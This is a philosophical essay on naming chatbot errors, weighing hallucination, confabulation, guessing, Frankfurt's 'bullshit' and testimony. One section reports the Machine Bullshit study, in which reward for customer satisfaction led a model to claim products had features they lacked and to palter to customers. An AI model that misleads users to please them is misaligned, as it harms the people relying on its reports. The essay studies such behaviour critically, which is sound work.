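*How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) quotes a definition of human hallucinations as "perceptual experiences that lack a sensory stimulus". In Scientific American, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that the word does not suit language models. Their example is Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. His eyesight normally keeps him in touch with his surroundings but fails on this occasion, whereas ChatGPT has no eyesight that could fail. The philosophers add that nothing unusual happens when ChatGPT produces a falsehood, because it generates false text in the same way as true text.

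The point about perception is right, at least for text. Pantsar and Fabry note that hallucination occurs in perception, while a chatbot's output is language production, which psychologists classify as a kind of action. The mismatch is smaller when a model describing a photograph mentions a dog that isn't in it, though there is no evidence that such a model has experiences either. *Chinese Chat Room*, a philosophical paper on AI hallucination, warns that the word "hallucination" presupposes perception and cognition, which could mislead the public about what current systems are.

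Pantsar and Fabry also hold that the metaphor fails because researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are. This standard seems too strict. They also count "life is hell" as a failed metaphor because religions describe hell so differently, but anyone who hears a friend say it knows what she means.

The claim that nothing unusual happens when a model hallucinates does less to distinguish models from people than it seems to, because philosophers disagree about how unusual human hallucination is. Disjunctivists think that seeing a dagger and hallucinating one, as Macbeth does, are fundamentally different states. Others think that the same kind of experience can occur in both cases and that only its cause differs. If this second group is right, a human hallucination need not be a special kind of experience, and the comparison with models becomes a little closer.

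A further complaint is about blame. In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater worry that a word from human psychology makes the program sound like an agent, which could shift responsibility away from its programmers and users. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like the word because it hides a weakness in their product. They offer this only as a suspicion, but they do point out that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 admits that "hallucination" may suggest human qualities and then goes on using it. The legal case suggests that the effect has limits, since it was the lawyer who got into trouble and not ChatGPT. In any case, "bullshitter", the name that Hicks and his co-authors prefer, also sounds like an agent. (The next section takes up their reasons for it.)

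None of the three errors fits the perceptual model well. The invented court cases come closest, but they seemed real to the lawyer and not, as far as anyone knows, to ChatGPT. The letter count resembles a fault of perception, since the model processes tokens rather than individual letters, but poor eyesight is a better comparison than hallucination. With bixonimania, the papers existed and the chatbots reported their contents accurately.

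### Filling a gap in memory

Many critics of the term "hallucination" prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for a false memory that a person produces without any intention to deceive. Confabulation is a classic symptom of Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking. When asked about yesterday, a patient who has spent the week on a hospital ward might sincerely say that he went to the office and had lunch with a colleague. The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, sees the same "creative gap-filling principle" in ChatGPT.

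Psychiatrists distinguish confabulations that a question provokes from ones that arise spontaneously. Benning (2023), in *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors*, applies this distinction to models. A request for a precedent may provoke an invented case, and a model may also add an invented reference that nobody asked for. Researchers found that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome confabulated when the right answer was "I don't know", and models also do badly on such questions.

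But the same patients confabulated about their own past, not about general knowledge, which is what models usually get wrong. Pantsar and Fabry emphasize this difference. They cite the philosopher Sarah Robins, who defines confabulation in memory as seeming to remember an event when the apparent memory is unrelated to any event in one's past or resembles one only by coincidence. A chatbot has no personal past to remember. Pantsar and Fabry add that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their lives, and that nothing suggests a chatbot does this.

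These are good reasons not to take the word literally, but weaker reasons to reject the metaphor, since a metaphor always compares things that differ. Pantsar and Fabry themselves approve of saying "I'm a little rusty today", which describes the mind as a machine even though minds don't rust.

The more important differences between confabulation and hallucination are in what goes wrong. Confabulation in a patient is usually a sign of damage, on some theories to whatever normally checks a memory after it is retrieved. Healthy people also confabulate, for instance when psychologists ask them to explain their own choices. A model that invents a court case has not suffered damage, and its basic loop has never included a checking step. Patients also tend to stand by their stories, while a chatbot will often apologise as soon as the user objects. The same loop writes both the story and the apology,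 so the apology is no better evidence of what the model "really" remembers.

Still, confabulation is quite a good name for the invented court cases. It is a bad name for the letter count, because the word was in the prompt and counting its letters did not require remembering anything about it. It is also wrong for bixonimania, because the chatbots' "memory" of the disease was faithful to what people had written.

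### Guessing

Scott Alexander dislikes the term "hallucination" because it makes models sound crazy. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he compares them to students. At school he guessed C on multiple-choice tests when he didn't know the answer, but he never wrote "Thomas Edison" when a test asked who invented the cotton gin, even though he sees a 10% chance that Edison is the answer to any question about who invented something in American history. A bolder student could make up a whole essay and cite a historian called John Smith. Almost nobody does this, because a one-in-a-million chance of a better grade isn't worth the embarrassment, but Alexander writes that models have no shame.

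The essay improves on the test-taking account of Kalai and colleagues by adding embarrassment, which explains why people leave questions blank even when the exam has no penalty for errors. A penalty can similarly discourage a model from guessing. If a guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, it stops being worthwhile once a wrong answer loses about a millionth of a point.

The essay is less accurate about pretraining, where it says that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones. That is true of the usual benchmarks. Pretraining, however, charges a model heavily for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Alexander's example is "I went out with my friend Mr. ____". Suppose the name is Smith in 1% of such texts. A calibrated model gives Smith 1%. A bold one gives Smith 90% and divides the other 10% among the remaining surnames in the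 right proportions. Measured by −ln p, their costs compare as follows:

when the name is Smith, the bold model saves ln(0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 4.5

when it is any other name, the bold model pays an extra ln(0.99 / 0.10) ≈ 2.3

Since the name is something else 99 times in 100, the bold model's loss is about 2.2 higher per text on average. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to spread probability across many surnames, and the program picks one only when it draws a token. The pressure to answer confidently comes mainly from the later tests.

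A model also probably doesn't always guess the way a student does. The student knows that C is a guess. Alexander thinks models also know when they are guessing, because researchers who look inside a model while it hallucinates see features related to deception. He originally wanted to call the outputs lies, until friends talked him out of it. But these features might respond to something that merely accompanies deception, such as the style of fiction. The truth probes in the section on what a model can tell about its own knowledge have the same problem. The better-tested internal signals separate known from unknown answers only moderately well. Some wrong answers may therefore be guesses that the model recognizes as guesses, like the student's C, while others may be like those of the quiz player who feels equally sure of everything.

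Guessing describes the invented court cases fairly well, though the word understates how reckless it is to invent them. A citation needs the names of the parties, a court, a year, a volume and a page. If a model had a one-in-ten chance of getting each of these right, independently of the others, the whole citation would be correct once in 100,000 attempts. The varying counts of Ds also look like guesses, whereas a model that answered "two" every time would be miscounting. The models' claims about bixonimania were not guesses, because the models had access to text that named the disease and described its symptoms and cause.

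### Ordinary error

Kalai and colleagues' theorem about classification suggests that hallucination needs no special explanation. A model writes errors for much the same reason that a poor spam filter lets spam through. Pantsar and Fabry reach a similar position from philosophy. They ask what any of the metaphors adds to "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". In their view, these mistakes are not bugs, because a program has a bug when it fails to run as its programmers intended, and a chatbot's design allows it to be right most of the time and wrong some of the time.

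Hicks, Humphries and Slater would object even to the word "mistake", because it suggests that the program was trying to tell the truth. That seems overcautious, since a calculator with a faulty chip gets a sum wrong without trying to do anything.

Plain words cover all three errors without implying anything about minds. But they don't distinguish between the errors, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to prevent them. They also leave out true statements with the same fault. If one of the lawyer's invented citations had happened to match a real case, it would not have been factually incorrect, but ChatGPT would have produced it in the same way and the lawyer would have had no better reason to rely on it. Robins's definition of confabulation handles this case better, because a confabulation that resembles the past only by coincidence is still a confabulation rather than a memory.

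The bixonimania hoax is a particular problem for the classification account because the theorem assumes that every training text is valid, which a hoax violates. A model that accepts "bixonimania is a rare condition" has classified the sentence correctly if whatever the sources state counts as valid, and incorrectly only if the sentence is checked against the world.

### Does a model hallucinate all the time?

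Some writers go to the other extreme and hold that a model does nothing but hallucinate. *A quick remark on so-called hallucinations in LLMs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, comes close to this view, though it uses the word "confabulate". It says that models "just make stuff up" because they have no connection to "ground truth". Their responses are consistent with a picture they have absorbed of what kinds of things exist, and if a response is also true of the world, that is "incidental". Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten makes a related claim, that a model starts out hallucinating 100% of the time and companies then reduce the rate.

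The usual argument is that the same process produces a model's true and false outputs, and the false ones are hallucinations, so the true ones must also be hallucinations that merely happen to be correct.

The premise about the process is accurate at one level of description, since the same network and the same loop produced both "Canberra" and "3 March". But much the same is true of human memory. Suppose a woman remembers locking her front door this morning, and her brother remembers locking his when in fact he forgot. As far as anyone can tell, both use the same brain systems to remember. By the reasoning above, her memory is a false memory that happens to be true. If that were right, there would be no difference between memory and false memory, and no reason to check his door before hers.

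The two memories differ in what they depend on. If the woman had not locked the door, she probably wouldn't remember locking it. Her brother remembers locking the door even though it is open, so his memory doesn't depend on his locking it in this way. Outputs of the same process can therefore differ in whether they are connected to the facts.

The same is true of a language model. If Australia had made Melbourne its permanent capital, people would have written "Melbourne", and the model would have learned to answer "Melbourne". But if the surveyor had been born in June, the training data would have been the same, and the model might still have drawn 3 March. The Canberra answer is therefore not true by coincidence. If it were, a model could hardly get one capital after another right, since picking at random from ten plausible cities each time would give twenty correct capitals only about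 once in 10²⁰ attempts.

Experiments on detection also suggest that true and false answers are not produced in exactly the same way. Semantic entropy separates them fairly well, and nothing in a model's behaviour could do so better than chance if the process were identical.

Evidence from inside the network shows that not everything in a model happens in the same way, since familiar names switch off Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal. But this evidence does not separate hallucinations from other outputs. The model that credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper went wrong on a familiar name, and "bixonimania" may well have become a familiar name too, once enough text about it existed. The reply to the argument doesn't need the evidence to draw that distinction, because the woman's memory and her brother's would still differ if brain scans showed no difference between them.

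The "everything" view is partly true. A network at the very start of training has random settings, so its output does not depend on any facts, and Alexander's figure of 100% is fair for that stage. People sometimes use the same words to claim that a model is indifferent to truth even when it is right. That claim is about what the model aims at, and it could be true even if every answer were connected to the facts.

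### Counting and repairing errors

"Hallucination", as most people use it, therefore covers several kinds of error. The invented court cases belong to a narrower kind, in which a model fills in specific details that depend on no record of the thing described. That is worth a name of its own, and "confabulation" is the best of the borrowed ones. The letter count and bixonimania are errors of other kinds, and they call for different tests and repairs:

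| Error | What the answer fails to depend on | Would asking again expose it? | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court cases | Any record of such a case | Probably, since invented details tend to vary | Look the case up, or decline to answer |
| Letter count | The letters of the word | Sometimes, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave both 2 and 3 | Spell the word out before counting |
| Bixonimania | A real disease | Probably not, since the hoax sources agree | Choose or weigh sources better |

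A benchmark's definition of hallucination determines which of these errors it counts. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, so they would count the invented cases and the miscounted letters, but not bixonimania if the model had learned of it in training. *Chinese Chat Room* reserves the word for made-up answers about the world. It sets aside "simple errors", which presumably include miscounted letters, but allows for hallucinations that come from unreliable sources, so it would count the invented cases and bixonimania. If a developer removed every hoax from the training data, the hallucination rate would fall under the second definition but not the first.

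Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, suggests a more mathematical boundary. On this view, a model hallucinates when the probabilities it gives to possible outputs differ greatly from those in the training data, so an unlikely token alone is not enough. Šekrst admits that this assumes error-free data, which developers rarely have. A model that repeats the bixonimania hoax matches its data well, so the definition would not count the error as a hallucination. The definition is also hard to apply to the surveyor's birthday, because the data contains no date for him to compare with the model's probabilities.

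Even a good definition of hallucination leaves out how much an error matters. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to tests that treat hallucination as a yes-or-no property. His example is a system that summarises a doctor's conversation with a patient. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting would probably do no harm. A simple count gives both errors the same weight, as it would an invented precedent in a legal brief and a wrong page number for a real one.

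Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that the word "hallucination" also suggests the wrong remedy. If a model is misperceiving its sources, the obvious remedy is to connect it to real ones, and they thought attempts to do this had failed. But in a later result on the HalluHard test, web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate. The metaphor therefore suggested a useful remedy, even if it explained the fault poorly. Neither Hicks et al. nor Pantsar and Fabry test whether readers who see the word "hallucination" understand chatbots any worse than readers who see "error".

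Searching the web could have made the errors about bixonimania worse by turning up the hoax papers. Training a model to say "I don't know" wouldn't have helped much either, since the model had an answer and a source for it. New text did help, and several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* reported the hoax in April 2026. In an interview quoted by Smithsonian magazine, Osmanovic Thunström said she had not expected the systems to take preprints so seriously, since "anything can end up there". Developers could give preprints less weight, but their models would then learn less from the sound research that appears there first.

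## Is a language model's output bullshit in the philosophers' sense?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination" because they think ChatGPT is indifferent to whether its output is true. They use the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did in his essay *On Bullshit* (1988, first published in 1986). A statement can be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense and still be sensible, well phrased and even true, although in everyday speech the word often just means nonsense. The charge therefore covers a chatbot's correct answers too, and Hicks and his co-authors accept this.

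### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt holds that lying requires an intention to deceive. A man who tells the police that his brother was at home on Tuesday, knowing that his brother was out, has to keep track of where his brother really was. His belief shapes what he says because he has to avoid revealing it.

A bullshitter does not keep track of whether what he says is true. Fisher's *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town he is visiting that its people make it wonderful. He has no idea whether this is true, since the town may owe everything to its natural resources. He also doesn't care whether his audience believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on the bullshitter: "his intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it". Frankfurt thought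 this made bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies, because the liar at least treats the truth as mattering.

Most of Frankfurt's descriptions of the bullshitter mention only what he lacks, but Frankfurt also writes that the bullshitter always misrepresents what he is up to. One of his examples doesn't fit this second idea. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over, and he was annoyed. On Frankfurt's reading, as Prospect magazine describes it, her disregard for accuracy bothered him. But Pascal was complaining about feeling ill, and she surely wasn't trying to mislead Wittgenstein about that.

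### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater deal with this tension by dividing bullshit into two kinds. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, and soft bullshit if he does not. The politician produces hard bullshit because he pretends to be sincere, while Pascal's remark was at most soft bullshit.

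"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to convey truths. Any intentions it does have come from its design, and its designers made it to produce text that people can't distinguish from human writing. ChatGPT will still be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely continuations of a text. But this doesn't show concern for truth, since a good human bullshitter is also often right, as some truth makes a story more convincing.

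A lack of intentions doesn't seem enough to make something a bullshitter, since a rock has none either. Hicks and his co-authors reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like claims about the world, and that its designers made it good at sounding convincing. They distinguish it from a dictionary in the same way, because a dictionary can help a student make an essay sound clever but doesn't write the essay.

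This reply deals with the rock but not a speaking clock. The clock has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths, and its makers designed it to announce the time in sentences that callers will believe. By the same reasoning, it would be a soft bullshitter. The obvious reason to exempt it is that its makers built it to give the right time. The argument therefore needs a premise about what a machine's makers designed it to do, even if the machine itself has no intentions.

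The case for hard bullshit is more tentative. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech, and so to pass for a speaker who has beliefs and something to say. Its training resembles selective breeding, and some philosophers think selection can give a system's states a purpose, much as evolution does for animals. If that is enough for ChatGPT to have intentions, it intends to mislead people about its agenda, mainly by giving the impression that it has one.

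They also use Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In their view, ChatGPT's behaviour is easier to predict if one credits it with the aims of a hard bullshitter than with a desire to convey the truth. They concede that this argument rests on controversial views about minds.

The claim about prediction can be checked, and newer models fit it less well. A system that wanted only to sound like a knowledgeable speaker would rarely decline to answer. That describes OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered nearly every question on SimpleQA and got most of them wrong. But Gemini 4 Carbon gave a partial answer or none to over a third of the AA-Omniscience questions and got very few wrong. Someone who assumed that it was trying to avoid errors would have predicted this much better. Chatbots also say things that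 an impostor would not. *The BS-Meter* (2024), a study of "sloppy" language in machine and human writing, quotes ChatGPT's reply to a question about whether it has a body: "As a large language model, I don't have a physical body."

### Indifference without a mind

Fisher thinks it is broadly right to connect language models with bullshitting, but she doubts that Frankfurt's definition applies to them as directly as Hicks and colleagues suggest. One doubt concerns indifference. A woman who doesn't mind which of two films she sees has an attitude of indifference, but it would be odd to call a doorknob indifferent just because it has no preference. Fisher notes that one could insist on this distinction, but for the sake of argument she allows a mere lack of attitude to count as indifference.

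Her main objection is that Frankfurt's definition concerns what a speaker says, and that on the standard view, saying something requires intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" don't greet anyone. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it isn't a speaker, and so it can't be a bullshitter of either kind. (Whether a model can tell anyone anything is a question for the next section.)

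This objection blocks the argument based on the model's lack of intentions, but the practical worry remains. People who ask chatbots factual questions want to know whether anything in the process that produced the replies took account of the truth, even if no one "said" them.

In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) also argues that critics have concluded too quickly that models are bullshitting. According to a summary on a psychology blog, the article's reason is that models lack the intentions and aims of Frankfurt's bullshitter. This is a good reason to doubt that they produce hard bullshit, but it is weaker against soft bullshit, which does not require an intention to mislead under the definition Hicks and his co-authors give.

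David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan published another response in 2025. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge 2025) finds that none of these three replies fully answers the original argument on its own terms. The criticism seems fair in Fisher's case, since she replaces Frankfurt's definition instead of showing that models, if we grant that they are speakers, don't meet the definition of soft bullshit. But replacing the definition may be the better way to address the practical worry.

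### John Major and the pond

Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning mental states. A machine engages in it if it answers a factual question with a claim it has not assessed for truth. The restriction to factual questions exempts fiction, since someone who asks for a story about a dragon does not want reliable information about dragons.

In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied that it had happened in the summer of 1992, perhaps at a garden party, that Major had come out soaked but smiling, and that the accident had made him more endearing to the public. In November she gave it the same prompt, and it replied that there was no record of the incident and that she might be misremembering.

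It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had started checking its answers, but she adds in a footnote that other users had still gotten false accounts from the same or similar prompts. Two replies would be weak evidence anyway, since answers to the same prompt vary. Fisher needs the example only to illustrate that a model could have "guardrails" against bullshitting.

Such guardrails could compare the finished text with online sources and remove or flag any claims that don't match. They could also recognise a factual question at the start and pass it to a search engine, or to Wolfram|Alpha, which computes answers from data. The guardrails don't have to be reliable for the chatbot to avoid bullshitting. A person who repeats a mistake from a bad newspaper is not bullshitting, and Fisher applies the same standard to machines. By that standard, a chatbot that searched the web for bixonimania, found the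 hoax papers and reported what they said would have made an error without bullshitting, which seems right.

It is hard to say what counts as assessing a claim. Fisher's example is semantic entropy, which he describes as a check against reference texts. But the method compares a model's answers with one another, so a false answer that the model repeats every time would pass.

People don't usually check their sentences before speaking either. Someone asked for the capital of Australia remembers Canberra and says so. If drawing on a good memory counts as taking account of the truth, a network's recall of a well-documented fact might count too, even without a separate check. If it doesn't count, much ordinary conversation is bullshit. Fisher regards next-word prediction without further constraint as bullshitting, so she would have to explain why human recall is different. Perhaps the difference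 is that people notice when nothing comes to mind, and usually stop. Models stop less reliably when they lack an answer, but the better ones now do so quite often.

### What is a language model for?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that a language model's function is to produce convincing text. Routledge argues that their critique has implausible implications and that the reasons it fails help explain what kind of function a model has. He draws on two philosophical accounts of function.

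In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. On this account, a language model's function depends on why its network has the settings it has. After pretraining, it has them because they predicted text well. Predicting text well is somewhat different from being convincing, since pretraining involves no audience to convince.

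Post-training then changes the settings for other reasons. If people rank the answers, training favours settings that produce answers they like. If a program compares the answers with correct ones, as it can for many maths problems, training favours settings that produce correct answers. Developers can use both methods on the same model, which then has more than one function.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024) takes little account of training for correctness. It mentions OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step, but doubts that this will fully solve the accuracy problem and questions whether the result would still be a language model. If such systems are not language models, the paper's conclusion may not apply to many of the chatbots people use in 2026.

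Frankfurt's distinction does not depend on why someone pays attention to the truth. A liar does so for a bad reason, and a reporter might check her facts only because she is afraid of being sued, but neither is a bullshitter. This answers the objection that a model aims at scores and not at truth because its developers train for accuracy to get high scores.

Training for accuracy can therefore give a model a truth-directed function, at least for the kinds of question on which the training has been effective. The function is much weaker where the model has no information. If a model gives the surveyor's birthday as 3 March because its training rewarded guessing, the answer is directed at truth only in the thin sense that a student's guess on a multiple-choice test is. But the examiner knows that students guess, while the model's user sees the date stated as fact. Presenting a guess as information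 comes close to what Frankfurt called misrepresenting what one is up to, even if nobody intended it.

The other account, by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, ties an artefact's function to the plan for using it. On this view, a company that offers a chatbot for answering factual questions gives it the function of answering them accurately. The chatbot may perform this function badly, but that makes it a bad tool rather than a bullshitter, like a clock that loses ten minutes a day.

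In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an opinion piece for Times Higher Education, Routledge also makes a practical objection, arguing that the word is counterproductive in education, where it undermines strategies for reducing harm and hides possible benefits. He asks instead for memorable concepts that pick out specific kinds of faulty output or use. This is reasonable, because if every output is bullshit, including the correct ones, the word doesn't help a student decide which sentences to check.

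### An index of indifference

Training on human approval could make a model less attentive to the truth, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure whether it does. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe. For each statement, p is the probability the model gives to its being true, and y is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

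BI = 1 − |r|

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

where μ₁ is the average p for statements the model affirms, μ₀ is the average for those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it affirms. The quantity r is a correlation, so it runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose three speakers give the same four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, but make different claims about them:

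| Speaker | Claims about the four statements | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | true, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lying | false, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Bullshitting | true, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |

The honest speaker and the liar get the same low score because their claims depend closely on what they believe. This captures Frankfurt's idea that the liar, unlike the bullshitter, responds to the truth.

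In the main experiment, an AI assistant in a simulated shop advised a customer who could see the prices of three products but not their features. The researchers varied the assistant's information about the cheapest product. It showed either that the product had the feature the customer wanted or that it lacked the feature, or it left this out. They tested small open models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

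| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information is missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29 on its scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products, its answers had not deteriorated in the same way. Liang and colleagues conclude that the change was more a loss of commitment to reporting the truth than confusion about it. The customers' ratings improved, and more than 80% of responses received the top score.

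Before the training, the model claimed that a product had the feature 87.5% of the time when it did and 11.8% of the time when it didn't, so its claims depended heavily on the facts. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that a bullshitter can be accurate and that the model was just producing likely text. But then they would need another way to describe what the training changed, because on their account the model was indifferent to truth all along.

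The experiment tested only one kind of reward, on models that are now old and very small, so it doesn't show that all post-training makes models indifferent to the truth. The researchers could use the same index to test whether rewarding correct answers has the opposite effect.

When the team also instructed larger models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking models to reason before answering didn't reliably help. In GPT-4o-mini, it increased empty rhetoric by about 21% and paltering (using true statements to mislead) by about 12%.

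### Does the index measure what Frankfurt meant?

The index measures whether claims depend on beliefs, which is not quite the same as whether a speaker pays attention to the truth. A shop assistant might answer his friends' questions honestly and reverse every answer for strangers. If both groups ask him the same questions equally often, his claims will have zero correlation with his beliefs and his index will be 1, even though he has to attend to the truth every time to know what to say.

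The opposite error is also possible. A politician who says only what pleases his audience might happen to believe all the pleasing statements and none of the unpleasant ones. If he affirms the pleasing statements and denies the others, his index will be 0, although he would have said the same things whatever he believed. A salesman who answers yes to every question may be the clearest bullshitter of all, but the formula gives no value for him because he denies nothing.

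The index also requires a belief to compare with the claim. Liang and colleagues estimate this belief by giving the model a multiple-choice question and taking the probability of the first token of its answer. They treat models as agents with "effective" beliefs and intentions, which many philosophers in this debate would dispute. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs can still use the result, but only to show that the model's sales advice differed from its answers to multiple-choice questions.

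Besides the index, the researchers counted four forms of bullshit in the models' responses: empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims. A language model did the counting, and it agreed with the majority of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases. The humans barely agreed with one another, however. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored between 0.03 and 0.18. (When at least 80% of them agreed on a case, the model always agreed too.)

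Not all of the four forms are bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Empty rhetoric is closer to what the philosopher G. A. Cohen called bullshit, which is text that nobody can make clear, whatever its author's attitude to truth. Frankfurt accepted that such text is also bullshit. Unverified claims fit Frankfurt's account better.

Paltering fits the philosophers' sense of bullshit worst. *Machine Bullshit* gives the example of an adviser who says "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" but leaves out the high risks. An adviser who does this on purpose has to know about the risks, so he is responding to the truth, as a liar does. In the simulated shop, paltering increased by about 58% after training, more than any other form, and the harm to customers' purchases associated with it nearly doubled.

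The index may therefore overstate the trained model's indifference. The model was behaving more like Frankfurt's liar if it mentioned a television's sharp picture because it had information that the set lacked the feature the customer wanted, and more like his bullshitter if it would have praised the picture anyway. A count of misleading answers can't distinguish the two. To do that, researchers would have to change only what the model is told about the feature and see whether it still talks about the picture.

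## Can a language model give testimony?

Fisher doubted that chatbots bullshit because, on the standard view, a system without intentions does not say anything. If that is right, a chatbot does not tell anyone the truth either. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer might still learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia, even though nobody told her.

Philosophers have theories about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker, and separate theories about what it takes to assert something. Chatbots come closer to meeting the conditions of some of these theories than of others.

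### Believing a stranger

In a Colorado State University master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) imagines hearing from an honest and usually accurate friend that the main road through town is closed. In a second version, the news comes from a new neighbour the hearer knows nothing about. The road is closed in both versions. Nearly everyone agrees that the friend's word justifies the belief, but philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's does.

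Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, so the neighbour's word is not enough. They get their name from the view that justification by testimony reduces to justification by other sources, such as perception, memory and inference (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*). Philosophers usually trace the view to David Hume, who thought that people rely on witnesses only because experience has shown them a "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". Elizabeth Fricker, a present-day reductionist, wants the hearer to assess the speaker each time. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, have lost her mind, or have seen them. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation of her words is that she is sincere and competent.

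A chatbot can pass Hume's test more easily than Fricker's. Hume's reasoning does not depend on the witness being a person. A user who has checked fifty of a chatbot's answers about capital cities and found them all correct has evidence that it is reliable about capitals, but not about birthdays. Fricker's test is harder to pass because the best explanation of the answer "Canberra" is that the model learned it from what people wrote, and sincerity plays no part in that explanation. The explanation still makes the answer likely to be true, so a reductionist can accept the user's belief as justified. But the user is then doing something closer to predicting rain from a barometer than to taking someone's word.

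Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason not to, so the neighbour's word is enough. Their arguments differ:

- Thomas Reid, who wrote in reply to Hume, thought that nature had given people matching dispositions, to speak the truth and to believe what others say.
- C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody could carry out Hume's check, because each person has compared only a tiny share of reports with the facts, and most of those comparisons relied on other reports.
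- Tyler Burge holds that people may accept whatever they understand as presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. An intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and rational sources tend towards truth.

Reid's argument does not apply to chatbots. He thought that people tell the truth naturally and lie only for a reason, whereas the process that generates a chatbot's answers produces a false date as easily as a true one. Coady's argument shows that anyone who checks a chatbot against an atlas is trusting the people who made the atlas, but this doesn't mean they should trust the chatbot in the same way.

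Burge's argument is the most generous. A chatbot's sentences are intelligible because the network learned from text by rational people, and if this indirect connection is enough, a user has a default right to believe both "Canberra" and the surveyor's birthday. She loses that right when she acquires a defeater, such as learning that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. After that, she needs a reason to think that the model is good at this kind of question, much as Hume would have required from the start. (How much evidence of this kind readers actually have is the subject of a later section.)

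DuVall is stricter and concludes that models are not credible ordinary testifiers under reductionism, anti-reductionism or dualism, a mixed view that requires both a reliable speaker and a hearer with positive reasons to believe the speaker. DuVall puts this more mildly in the thesis's introduction, allowing that people can trust a model in this role if they do a lot of work themselves. DuVall also finds that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances. This seems backwards, since experts usually have to meet a higher standard than ordinary testifiers.

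People arguably trust an expert only within a field, but trust an ordinary speaker on whatever comes up. A cardiologist may be excellent on heart valves and also make up stories about her holidays. Her patients can still rely on her medical advice, though her friends have to be careful about believing her stories. Similarly, users can rely on a model with a good record on tax law for tax questions, even if it often invents birthdays, but they have to be careful about trusting it on other subjects.

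### The speaker's guarantee

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think both sides of this dispute treat a speaker's words too much like evidence. A photograph of a full car park is evidence that a shop is open, whatever the photographer intended. A shop assistant who says "We're open until six", by contrast, gives her word and takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. On this assurance view, her guarantee gives the hearer a kind of reason to believe her that a photograph can't provide.

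This view most clearly rules out testimony by chatbots. A system that cannot take responsibility cannot offer a guarantee, so neither its statement about Canberra nor its statement about the surveyor is testimony. Its output may still give users evidence, as the photograph does.

Chatbots can sound responsible. In an exchange quoted in *beyond bullshit*, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been. It apologised before finding out what the answer was or whether it had given one. A shop assistant would normally want to find out what she had said before accepting responsibility for a mistake, and she might refund the money.

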